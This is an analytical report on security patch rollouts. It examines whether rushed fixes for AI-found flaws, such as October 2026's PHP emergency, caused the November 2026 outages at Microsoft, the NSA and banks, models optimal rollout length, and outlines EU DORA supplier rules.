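The vendor can do some of its monitoring on its own machines, before any outsider has the fix. Unless someone leaks the update, attackers can't compare it with the old version to find the flaw, so waiting adds the least risk at this stage. But as Weston pointed out, a vendor's own machines are not a fair sample of its customers'. For open-source software, even this stage may be impossible, because the fix is often visible in the public code before anyone has built a release from it.

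A company that runs the software on its own servers has an advantage because customers never receive the changed code. An outside attacker can at most notice that the service now refuses a 200-character file name. In early 2018 Azure used this advantage to quickly install fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, on millions of machines. The flaws were already public, so the hurry was justified. Azure still monitored the rollout with Gandalf, but tuned it to miss as little as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers on hand to investigate every alarm.

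## The outages of November 2026

Azure had engineers to spare when it rushed out its fixes in 2018. By autumn 2026 many organisations had far longer queues of fixes to work through, and this appeared to cause a run of outages between 12 and 17 November. Microsoft 365 customers lost their email for almost a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States, Chase customers could not access their money, and the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network failed. Three people familiar with private talks told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. According to Stanciuc's summary of their account, the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

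AI-driven patching can have caused an outage only if someone hurried to install a security fix for a flaw that AI found. The evidence for this varies widely between outages. It is strongest for the NSA, whose case goes back to an emergency four weeks earlier.

### The PHP emergency of October

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and many other systems for publishing websites. On 21 October its maintainers released an urgent update for two flaws that let an attacker take full control of a server. Nearly 70% of websites needed it, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). The security firm Wiz, which helped find the flaws, said that every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of them. OpenAI called the case "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

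People had known about one of the flaws since PHP's 2024 security audit, the first by outsiders in several years, according to the PHP Foundation's account in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The security team decides by consensus and could not agree on a repair. The options could have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or forced changes to many extensions that other people maintain. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. Work on the repair stalled and restarted for months.

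AI removed the main argument for waiting, which was that the old PHP bugs seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif used AI earlier in 2026 to turn such bugs into working attacks. The PHP team began to treat the problem as serious in August. Human auditors had pointed to at least one of the two flaws before AI proved it was dangerous, so "AI-found" describes that flaw only loosely. Other projects also have lists of old bugs once judged harmless, and those judgments may no longer hold.

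Two months of preparation still ended in a rush. On the evening of 20 October, earlier than planned, PHP's maintainers warned users to get ready for an upgrade that was not yet available. Operators knew that their servers had a critical hole, but they had no fix to install until the next day. Cloudflare switched on rules to block the attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October and soon saw attempts to use the flaws. Krebs's sources said that attackers were already exploiting them. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr had also seen attempts, many using tools built with AI's help, but said that nobody had yet succeeded. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) includes both his account and Cloudflare's.

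Hundreds of websites went offline that Wednesday, including government sites in Europe. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes governments and companies all over the world taking sites offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). *PHP2Shell*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), notes that operators took sites down as a precaution, so the downtime is no evidence that anyone had hacked them.

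This was still a correlated outage, because hundreds of organisations closed their sites on the same day after hearing the same warning about the code they all ran. Closing a site is a crude defence, but it works well if the owner can do without the site for a while, because attackers can't reach the server while staff test the fix. A ministry can close an information page for a day, but a bank can't close its payment server, so it has to choose between installing an untested patch and staying exposed. By 30 October Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted. It is impossible to say how much of that was due to the closures and how much to preparation or quick patching.

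PHP's maintainers fixed the two flaws in versions 8.2 to 8.5 but no longer support 8.1 or older. Organisations on unsupported versions had to upgrade, which changes much more of the software than a small fix does, or rely on someone else to adapt the fix.

### The NSA's patches

NSANet, the network on which NSA staff exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently on Tuesday 17 November, 27 days after the PHP fixes came out. The disruption lasted three days. In a television interview, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed it to patching after the PHP discoveries, which he said had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

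The NSA said only that its systems had degraded during "scheduled routine maintenance". This is consistent with Clayton's explanation, because installing a patch is maintenance. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed his explanation, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several more. Nobody has published a technical report, but a named official with access to the facts has blamed the patches, which hasn't happened for any of the other outages. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a survey of the week by a software engineer who studies failures, found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching only for the NSA outage.

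It is less clear whether the NSA hurried. If it first patched these systems on 17 November, it took nearly four weeks, while CISA allows federal agencies three days in the most dangerous cases. A classified internal network is also harder for attackers to reach than a public website, so there was less reason to skip tests. But staff can still rush a patch in its fourth week if a hundred others are waiting. Matishak wrote on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. According to Hochstein's summary, it was one of the October pair, in which case both may have helped find it.

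Many thousands of organisations installed the same PHP fixes, but failures on this scale seem to have been rare. The most likely explanation is that the update clashed with something particular to the NSA's systems, as the length check clashed with one bank's 70-character file name. A trial restart on a spare copy of the NSA's own servers might have caught the problem, but a canary group of other organisations would not have. Recovery was slow because logging in strains NSANet more than anything else staff do there. Even after the network was working again, the agency kept staggering arrivals at its headquarters to limit that strain.

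### Microsoft 365: a July change that failed in November

Microsoft's outage was much larger and, unlike the NSA's, has a detailed official explanation. It affected Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes the Exchange Online email service, Teams and other office software. It started at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning in New York, and lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. It reached 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). The affected services included the security product Defender and Intune, which organisations use to manage their computers, so some customers may have had trouble with their security tools as well as their email.

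Connections to Exchange Online pass through a set of gateway servers. In July Microsoft installed a Windows change made only for these servers, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the change then made newer servers seize up under heavy load.

The fault was lock contention, in which processor cores wait for access to the same piece of data because a lock lets only one core use it at a time. A server with more cores has more of them waiting, so Microsoft's newest and most powerful machines were affected most. With enough traffic, the waiting used up the server's processor time and memory, and it stopped responding. The change had passed Microsoft's load tests, but those tests "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores", in the company's words, which Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software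 Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reproduces from *The Register*. The test traffic was also unlike the real traffic.

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November. Some gateway servers were out of service, removing almost 14% of capacity, traffic from Teams had moved automatically onto the Exchange gateways about 15 hours earlier, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, and five days later to planned maintenance. It maintains that the gateways would have coped with all three conditions without the defect. The revision still matters for the lesson, because a company can postpone planned maintenance.

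With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining one carries about 16% more traffic. When one of them locked up, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, as designed, and those locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If the whole fleet's traffic falls on a fifth of the servers, each gets five times its normal share, and repeated connection attempts add more. Every server that engineers restarted was overwhelmed immediately.

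Barriers that should have kept the failure inside one region also did not work, and Microsoft's preliminary report did not determine why. If the barriers had kept North American traffic out of East Asia, servers there might have stayed up, because the outage began after midnight in Beijing, when local traffic was light.

Microsoft's usual way of undoing a change did not help because the change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the code's earlier behaviour. They started installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage began. Despite the urgency, Microsoft staged the installation, bringing servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. Webmail was normal everywhere by 14:17, about seven hours after installation began. Writing the update had taken twice as long.

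### What a slower rollout would have missed

Microsoft says that it deployed the July change without impact. As with Google's faulty code in May 2025, nothing triggered the fault during the rollout, and a longer rollout might not have helped. Suppose that a large shift of Teams traffic happens on one day in 20, and that a capacity shortage as big as November's independently happens on one day in 20. Both would then happen on the same day about once in 400 days. A team that watched the change for 30 days, as long as Gandalf's slower check runs at Azure, would have only about a 7% chance of seeing this. Watching for three months would raise the chance to about 20%, but no vendor could hold back every fix that long.

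The frequencies are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. If a fault appears only under unusual conditions, creating those conditions on purpose is a better way to find it than waiting longer. Microsoft could have sent two or three times the normal traffic to a few of the live servers with the most cores, while the rest of the fleet ran as usual. Overloading a single machine would probably have revealed the defect.

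If Microsoft had kept the old code behind a feature flag, the repair would have been shorter, because engineers would not have had to build a new update before restarting the servers. But Microsoft would have had to maintain both versions of the code for months.

None of this supports the claim about rushed fixes. Office Watch and *The Register* describe the July change as a fix, but not as a security fix. The defect was absent from the standard version of Windows, so it presumably did not come from Microsoft's monthly customer updates, whose size had caused the alarm. The outage provides almost no evidence about AI, though it is the best available evidence on the problems that gradual release misses.

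Microsoft, quoted by Office Watch, says Exchange Online cannot switch to another gateway "for scale reasons". Microsoft's remaining repairs run into 2027, and some have no date.

### Routers, backups and bank software

The other organisations have published much less. The table gives the cause that each has stated, or that others have stated for it.

| Outage | Stated cause | Who stated it | Tie to a security fix |
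|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Windows defect from July, exposed by load | Microsoft, in a final report | Not shown |
| FAA, 13 November | Overloaded network, possibly after work on a router | The FAA, as an early finding | None reported |
| Workday, 13 November | Backup site wrote to live databases | Workday, through its customers | None reported |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None given | Nobody | Unknown |
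| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in hardware systems on its premises | The bank, in a short post | Alleged |
| NSA, 17 November | Systems failed to restart after PHP patches | Director of National Intelligence | Yes |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Apple, to the press | Unknown |

The FAA says 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds saturated its telecommunications network, and its explanation does not involve patches. Hochstein gives the working hypothesis that a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, set this off. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, adds that the contractor L3Harris had been installing the router and that the investigation points to a second site as well. Flights stopped for four hours. Someone might replace an old router for security reasons, but nobody has suggested that here.

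Workday's payroll and personnel software failed when programs at its disaster-recovery site, a standby copy meant to take over in an emergency, unexpectedly wrote to customers' live databases and left the data inconsistent. Hochstein found no public report from the company, only what customers and journalists had passed on. According to one headline he collected, a test of the backup caused the failure. If so, a precaution against outages caused this one, as one did at Cloudflare in February.

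Chase's term "software bug" leaves open whether a patch was at fault, since the bug could have arrived in a security patch the previous weekend or been there for ten years. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to "the banking outages" as well as the NSA's. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had trouble that week. According to Gioino, the bug at Chase also kept Wells Fargo customers from their money, and according to the Associated Press headline that Hochstein cites, JPMorgan's problem delayed online banking at other major banks. At least part of the trouble at the three banks was therefore a single failure that spread because the banks exchange payments with each other.

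Apple confirmed that an internal update had disrupted iCloud, Apple Pay and other services, but did not say whether it was a security fix, a new feature or something else. A fault at United lasted about an hour and a half and cut pilots off from messages and from the final weight of their aircraft, and no explanation has appeared. Hochstein also lists sign-in trouble at the hotel company Marriott and errors in Anthropic's services, both unexplained. The *Wall Street Journal* found that most of the organisations blamed upgrades that had gone wrong. This does not by itself support the patching theory, because companies upgrade their systems for many reasons besides security.

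### Coincidence or a rush to patch

The people who blame patches are well placed to know. Banks and agencies know what they installed, and Warner's committee oversees the intelligence agencies. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that "some of the recent outages are a consequence of a deluge of patches". But these accounts are probably not independent. Warner's office may have learned about the banks from the same private talks that the *Washington Sun* described, and Arora did not say which outages he meant. The banks and Arora also have interests at stake. A bank looks better if it was rushed by AI than if it let a bug into its payment systems, and Arora's company sells protection against attacks.

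Warner's office also made a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. It linked patches to the problems at the NSA and the banks, but Forlini does not report that it blamed patches for the Microsoft or FAA outages.

*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the *Washington Sun*'s story misleading and rightly calls the wider theory unproven. It also argues that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the anonymous sources. That is fair for the FAA, but JPMorgan's bug and the NSA's maintenance are both compatible with a bad patch, and Clayton has confirmed one at the NSA.

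Administration officials have insisted that the outages were not connected. This does not rule out shared urgency as a common cause, because urgency would produce unrelated mistakes in unrelated systems, with no technical link for an investigator to find.

The strongest case for coincidence comes from Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of outages. Mark Giles, research director at its parent company Ookla, told Gioino that the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence" and that nothing really linked the outages. The site received 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number, but Microsoft's outage accounted for nearly 3.9 million of them. Without it, the total would have been about one and a half times a normal week's.

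Downdetector defines a large outage as one that draws more than 50,000 US reports for a company in a day, and records slightly more than one a week. That week it had four. If large outages were independent and arrived at an average of 1.1 a week, the chance of at least four in a given week would be

1 − e^(−1.1) × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1²/2 + 1.1³/6) ≈ 2.6%

or about one week in 39. An ordinary year should contain one or two such weeks, and more if people are free to choose where the seven days begin, as they were here. Four large outages in a week are therefore weak evidence of a common cause. The same arithmetic gives a week of five or more only once in about three and a half years, yet Downdetector saw two in the past year, one of them Christmas week. Large outages evidently bunch together somewhat for reasons of their own.

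Giles also noted that, leaving the pandemic years aside, outages in the US and Britain have become rarer since about 2022. That is a weaker argument, because the surge in patches began only in mid-2026 and a long decline could easily hide the start of a reversal. October is a better test, because Microsoft released a record number of fixes and PHP's users had their emergency, yet Downdetector reported a quiet month. If hurried patches regularly caused large outages, some should have appeared then. A defender of the theory can answer that problems take time to surface, and that the NSA's took four weeks.

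The number of services with reported problems on 17 November fits the theory better. Downdetector flagged 67 US services that day, the most of any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day. Some of the 67 probably relied on Apple, or drew complaints from people who blamed the wrong company. But a shared rush to patch would also produce many small failures on one day. Downdetector can't separate these explanations because it records complaints, not causes. It also wouldn't show an outage on a classified network like the NSA's, which has no public users to complain.

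To tell whether patching caused the outages, investigators would need to know which change triggered each failure, whether it was a security fix, and which tests the team had skipped. Microsoft has supplied these details for its own outage, and they suggest that patches were not the cause. Knowing that each organisation had installed security fixes shortly before it failed would help little, because Microsoft's October fixes, about eight times as many as a year earlier, had gone to nearly every large organisation, including those that had no outage.

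### Shared code, shared vendors and shared haste

Most of the damage that week came from shared vendors. Thousands of organisations lost email at the same time because one company ran it for all of them, on gateways with the same defect. They had no say in the July change. Workday's customers and shops that took Apple Pay were in the same position. The payment delays at other banks show that a bank can also depend on a competitor it never chose as a supplier. In each case, the shared supplier is enough to explain why the victims were affected together, whether or not haste, AI or a security fix was involved.

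In October, flaws in PHP put most of the web at risk on the same morning because so many sites shared its code. Most of the harm operators reported was downtime they had chosen. In November the NSA ran the same code as everyone else but was apparently the only one to have a failure, so the PHP update looks much less dangerous as a common cause of breakage than PHP's flaws did as a common route for attack.

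Shared urgency was certainly also a factor in October, when a single warning had operators everywhere working overnight. Showing that it caused the November outages as well would require examples of organisations with different software and different suppliers that failed because they were all hurrying. The NSA is the only confirmed candidate, though there is some doubt that it was hurrying, and one case is not enough to establish a correlation. JPMorgan could settle whether it is a second case by saying when the bug entered its systems and what the change that introduced it was for.

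## How long to take over a rollout: weighing attack against breakage

Researchers have been trying for more than twenty years to weigh the risk of installing a bad fix against the risk of leaving machines open to attack.

### Ten days or thirty

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised administrators on when to install a patch that a vendor has already released. The chance that the patch will prove bad falls as other people install it and report trouble. The chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools. If installing the patch costs next to nothing, the administrator should do it as soon as

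p_fail(t) ≤ C · p_breach(t)

Here p_fail(t) is the chance that a patch with no reported trouble by day t is bad, p_breach(t) is the chance that staying unpatched until day t leads to a break-in, and C is the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of a bad patch.

To estimate the chance that a patch is bad, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had patched 112 of the flaws and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, about one in six. The median time before a vendor announced a problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. The risk of a bad patch dropped quickly at first and then levelled off, with bends in the curve at about 10 and 30 days, so Beattie and colleagues suggested patching at one of those two points. Shostack, a co-author, noted on the Bugtraq mailing list that they had not compared how much harm the bad patches did.

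Beattie and colleagues based the 10- and 30-day delays entirely on the patch side of the formula, because they could not get usable data on break-ins. They would have reached the same delays whether attackers needed an hour or a year. That was tolerable in 2002, when earlier research had found that attacks peaked long after the fix came out. It is much harder to defend now, because attackers have used 63% of exploited internet-facing flaws within a week, by CrowdSec's figures. Waiting is also less useful than it was, because a vendor that monitors its customers' machines can see a crash within minutes. Beattie and colleagues noted in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, but they did not expect everyone to listen. Dependabot has since made waiting the default.

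Later economic models mostly stopped looking for a single best delay. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (2012) is typical. It compared military and financial organisations and found that the military, which is less sensitive to cost, tends to patch its networks as soon as a fix arrives. Both kinds of organisation avoid immediately installing irregular patches on client machines because doing so is expensive. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* examined rules based on one measure, such as elapsed time or severity, and found that some are never the best choice and that none suits every system.

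Unlike an administrator with one server, who can only patch it or wait, a vendor with a million machines can patch some of them first and watch what happens. It therefore has to decide how long the rollout should take.

### A model of rollout length

Suppose a vendor sends a fix to its machines at an even pace over T days. The fix is bad with probability p, and a bad fix breaks every machine that receives it, at a cost of C_o each. The vendor notices the breakage after d days and stops the rollout. If T is at least d, a fraction d/T of the machines have the fix by then, so the expected cost of breakage is p·C_o·d/T per machine.

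Meanwhile, attackers compromise unpatched machines at a rate of h per day, at a cost of C_a each. A machine waits T/2 days on average, so attacks cost h·C_a·T/2 per machine. The total is

cost(T) = p·C_o·d/T + h·C_a·T/2

A longer rollout lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

best T = √(2·p·C_o·d / (h·C_a))

and the cost is then √(2·p·C_o·d·h·C_a). Releasing the fix at once costs p·C_o, because every machine has it before anybody notices a problem. Staging is therefore cheaper only if p·C_o is greater than 2·d·h·C_a. When staging is worthwhile at all, the best rollout lasts at least twice as long as the vendor takes to notice trouble.

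Suppose the fix for the banks' file-transfer server has a 2% chance of being bad, a break-in does 20 times as much damage as a broken server, and the vendor needs six hours to notice a fault. If attackers compromise one unpatched server in 10,000 each day, the best rollout takes about 2.2 days. Its expected damage is equivalent to 4.5 broken servers per 1,000, compared with 20 per 1,000 if the vendor releases the fix to every server at once.

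| Unpatched machines compromised per day (h) | Best rollout | Cost compared with releasing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 7.1 days | 7% |
| 0.01% | 2.2 days | 22% |
| 0.1% | 17 hours | 71% |
| 0.2% | 12 hours | 100% |
| 1% | at once | 100% |

Small errors in the length of a rollout matter little. A rollout twice or half as long as the best one causes 25% more combined harm from attacks and breakage, and a vendor that misjudges h by a factor of four is off by only that much. Large errors do far more harm, especially when the rollout is too slow. If a vendor takes 2.2 days to patch a flaw that attackers are using against 1% of unpatched machines a day, the harm is about eleven times what it would be if the vendor released the patch to everyone at once.

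If the first group of machines is a good test, the vendor can also do better than an even pace by sending the fix to 1% of the servers, waiting six hours and then sending it to all the rest. If the first group always reveals a bad fix, the loss is 0.7 broken servers per 1,000 instead of 4.5. The loss stays below that of the even rollout as long as the first group reveals at least four in five bad fixes. A vendor whose first group resembles its customers' machines should therefore start with a few servers and then update the rest quickly. A vendor whose customers have many unusual setups has more reason to keep a steady pace.

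Work on ordinary software features has led to similar schemes. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) compares three ways to set the pace: by a timetable, by how much data the vendor needs to detect harm, and by the harm measured so far. In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), the vendor sets a budget for losses and expands the rollout as fast as it can while keeping the chance of exceeding the budget low. Either paper's approach could work for a security fix if the vendor also counted the harm from leaving machines unpatched.

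### Testing the assumptions

The next table changes one feature of the model at a time, except in the third row, which adds to the second. The middle two columns keep h at 0.01% a day.

| Assumption | Best rollout | Cost compared with releasing at once | Releasing at once wins if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 days | 22% | 0.2% a day |
| Shared outages cost more | 3.4 days | 3% | 3% a day |
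| Shared outages and shared break-ins both cost more | 1.6 days | 9% | 0.4% a day |
| Half of bad fixes fail only after the rollout | 1.6 days | 66% | 0.1% a day |
| A bad fix breaks 1 machine in 100 | at once | 100% | 0.002% a day |

In the original model, a thousand broken machines are a thousand times as bad as one, which understates the harm when banks fail together. The second row assumes that the harm per broken machine rises steadily from 1 when few are broken to 10 when all are, and staging then looks far better. A vendor that counts only its own losses would miss this, because the extra harm falls on its customers and the public.

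Attacks can also hit many organisations together. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign against print-management software that broke into 440 servers in 48 countries, some in under 30 seconds. The third row therefore applies the same tenfold penalty to break-ins when nearly every machine is still unpatched. This cancels much of the advantage of going slowly, so the best rollout is shorter than in the original model. Concentration is thus a reason for a slower rollout only to the extent that shared outages are worse than shared break-ins. For a payment system, shared outages may well be worse for a few hours, but a break-in that destroys the banks' records would be worse than any outage.

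Latent defects, such as a log file that slowly fills a disk, do the same damage at any rollout speed. If half of bad fixes have such defects, staging reduces the damage by about a third instead of more than three quarters, and the vendor should go somewhat faster because a slow rollout catches fewer bad fixes.

The last row matters most for ordinary updates. Few updates crash every machine that loads them, as CrowdStrike's file did. The faulty length check would stop one bank in a hundred. If most bad fixes are like that, breakage does little harm to the average machine, and under the model it is better to send the fix to everyone at once unless attacks are very rare. The one bank would still be harmed, but it is better for that bank to prevent this by testing the fix on an ordinary night's files than for the vendor to delay the fix and leave the other 99 exposed.

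The model also assumes that attackers are equally active throughout, but the first release helps them because they can learn from the patch. If they need nine hours to build an exploit, as in the case Dream's researchers watched, a rollout that finishes within nine hours carries no added risk of attack. Even if they then compromise 1% of unpatched machines a day, the combined harm from attacks and breakage is 38% lower with a rollout of ten and a half hours than with an immediate release. Attackers' ability to learn from the patch is therefore a reason to keep the rollout short, but not necessarily to release at once.

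That head start may not exist. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what the bug was about, before the patch was public. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw as attracting more and more attackers until the owner patches it. If h began at 0.01% and rose by 0.01 percentage points each day, the best rollout would shrink from 2.2 days to about 1.6. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, attackers choose between using a flaw they found themselves and studying the vendor's patch. Of the five abilities the model varied, attackers' skill at studying patches affected the results least. If attackers can find flaws unaided, hiding the patch from them helps less.

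Attackers may also adapt to the pace defenders choose. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses a game with eight invented flaws to show that the rule that looks best against past attacks may not be best once attackers respond to it. If vendors always took a week over flaws they considered minor, those flaws would become more attractive to attackers, and the policy itself would raise h.

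### Estimates for the inputs

The chance of a bad fix has the longest record of any input to the model. Beattie and colleagues' figure of one in six includes every revised patch, and Li and Paxson's figure of nearly 5% includes any harm to the software. Neither figure measures the share of a vendor's fixes that would break most machines, which the example sets at 2%. If AI-written fixes were twice as likely to break most machines, the best rollout would lengthen by about 40%, from 2.2 days to 3.2.

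The biggest change since 2002 is how quickly vendors notice problems. With the old median detection time of 17.5 days, a worthwhile rollout would have to last at least five weeks, and at h = 0.01% the vendor would do better to release to everyone at once. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appear within an hour, which is why staging a rollout over a day or two can work.

The cost of a break-in relative to that of a bad patch is mostly guesswork. Beattie and colleagues knew of no systematic research on it and thought the two costs might often be about equal, since both can end in reinstalling the machine. If the costs are equal (C_a = C_o), the best rollout in the example takes 10 days. If a break-in costs 20 times as much, it takes 2.2 days.

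*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on h. It compares the 13 large American firms that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model with Chinese technology firms that did not. Before the programme, attackers used 1.4% of the American firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. The AI seems to have found mostly flaws that attackers were not using.

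These are shares of flaws, while h is a share of machines. As a rough conversion, if attackers who use a flaw break into 1% of unpatched machines a day, then h averages 0.014% at the old share and 0.005% at the new one, and the best rollouts would take 1.9 and 3.2 days. But these averages combine two very different cases. For the few flaws under attack, h is 1% and the vendor should release at once. For the rest, h is close to zero and a rollout of a week or two does little harm. Knowing which case applies helps a vendor more than any refinement of the formula. Much of the decline that Mosk found was in flaws already under attack at disclosure, which are the easiest for a vendor to recognise.

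Even then, the rate is hard to learn in time. Six days after the PHP fixes came out, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses data on 350 campaigns by 86 advanced hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 to work out which would have succeeded against an organisation that updated five common Windows programs at different speeds. Waiting a month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9 compared with updating immediately, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. Even with immediate updates, 14% to 33% of attacks would have succeeded. The shortest delay tested was a month, so the results don't show the difference between two days and ten. The odds also apply only to organisations that such a group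 has already chosen to attack, so converting them to h requires knowing how often that happens.

### Easing the trade-off

Besides choosing the best rollout time, a vendor can reduce the total loss by lowering one of the inputs. The minimum loss is proportional to the square root of each input, so cutting any one of them to a quarter halves the loss. If the vendor in the example noticed faults in one hour instead of six, the best rollout would take 22 hours, and the loss would fall from 4.5 broken servers per 1,000 to 1.8. Releasing at once would then be better only if h exceeded 1.2% a day.

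Tested rollback helps even more. If it cut the harm from a broken server to a tenth, releasing the patch to all servers at once would cause a loss of 2 per 1,000, less than half that of the best staged rollout without it. That figure holds only if rollback works on machines that have already failed, and it leaves out any attacks through the hole that rollback reopens.

Updating exposed machines first also helps. Suppose 10% of the servers face the internet and carry 90% of the risk of attack. Updating them first in an even rollout cuts the loss from attacks by four fifths, which lengthens the best rollout to five days and lowers the total loss to 2 per 1,000.

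The US government's rules use the same principle. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the four questions behind CISA's June directive: whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether the machine is reachable from public networks, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. If an automated attack on a flaw would give total control, but nobody is known to have used the flaw yet, the deadline is 3 days for an exposed machine and 60 days for an internal one.

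A temporary defence can lower h while the rollout continues. A filter that stopped 90% of attacks would make a rollout of about a week the best choice, at 1.4 per 1,000. *REFN* (2025) tests a system in which an AI model writes such filters for network equipment. Installing one interrupted a device for about a second. Administrators who patched by hand or with patch-management software took at least 4 days and 22 hours on average to get a fix in place. *Talos* (2017), which is unrelated to Cisco's research unit, proposes workarounds inside the program that neutralise a flaw until the patch is ready. A correct patch can take a while to write, and nine of the flaws it studied needed between two and six attempts. But a filter is itself an update and carries the risks that Cloudflare met in December.

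Switching off the vulnerable service removes the risk entirely. Beattie and colleagues left this option out of their model because they thought anyone who can do without a service probably should not be running it. Hundreds of organisations switched services off during the PHP emergency, and *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that federal agencies may meet CISA's deadline by disabling a vulnerable system or taking it off the internet. If a day without the service does as much harm as a broken server, switching it off for a day is worthwhile only when the chance of a break-in that day is above 5%.

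Organisations can also install fewer updates. Di Tizio and colleagues found that installing only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws, 12% of all updates, gave about the same protection as installing every one. Skipping the other 88% removes most of the chances for an update to break something. This works less well for Windows because its updates are cumulative, so there is little to skip.

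Writing fixes faster with AI may help less than these measures. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation and found that removing the time needed to write a patch barely changed the share of machines attackers could reach, because deployment took much longer. *The Oracle's Gambit* instead found that defenders' ability to write and test patches mattered most for whether attacks succeeded. For a vendor deciding on a rollout, testing is the more promising of the two. Tests that caught three quarters of bad fixes before release would halve both the length of the best rollout and the combined harm from attacks and breakage.

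## Rules for suppliers that many institutions depend on

A vendor that chooses the rollout that costs it least ignores most of the harm a shared outage does to its customers and the public. Financial regulators in the European Union and Britain recently gained powers to make a few large suppliers take that harm into account. In 2026, many of the same regulators also told banks and their suppliers to patch faster.

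### The European Union's list of critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied across the EU since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage their computer systems and also covers some of their suppliers. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides cloud computing, software, data analysis or network services to a financial firm counts as a supplier under the Act, but only those designated as critical come under EU-level oversight. The three agencies that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets, together called the European Supervisory Authorities, decide which suppliers are critical.

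Article 31 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives the European Supervisory Authorities four criteria for designating a technology supplier as critical: how much a large failure at the supplier would damage financial services, how important the firms that use it are, how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts.

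The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers to the financial sector on 18 November 2025. Its 19 companies include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the software companies SAP and IBM. The other 13 are the consultancies and computer-services firms Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services, the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion, the telecommunications companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, and the financial-technology and data suppliers Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG.

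The list does not include CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Anthropic or OpenAI, although it does include Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. The replacement criterion may help explain why no specialist security company qualified, since a bank can move to another security product over some months. But that criterion suits the risk of a supplier going out of business better than the risk of it sending out a bad update. If an update crashes all of a bank's computers, the availability of other vendors does not help the bank restore them that day.

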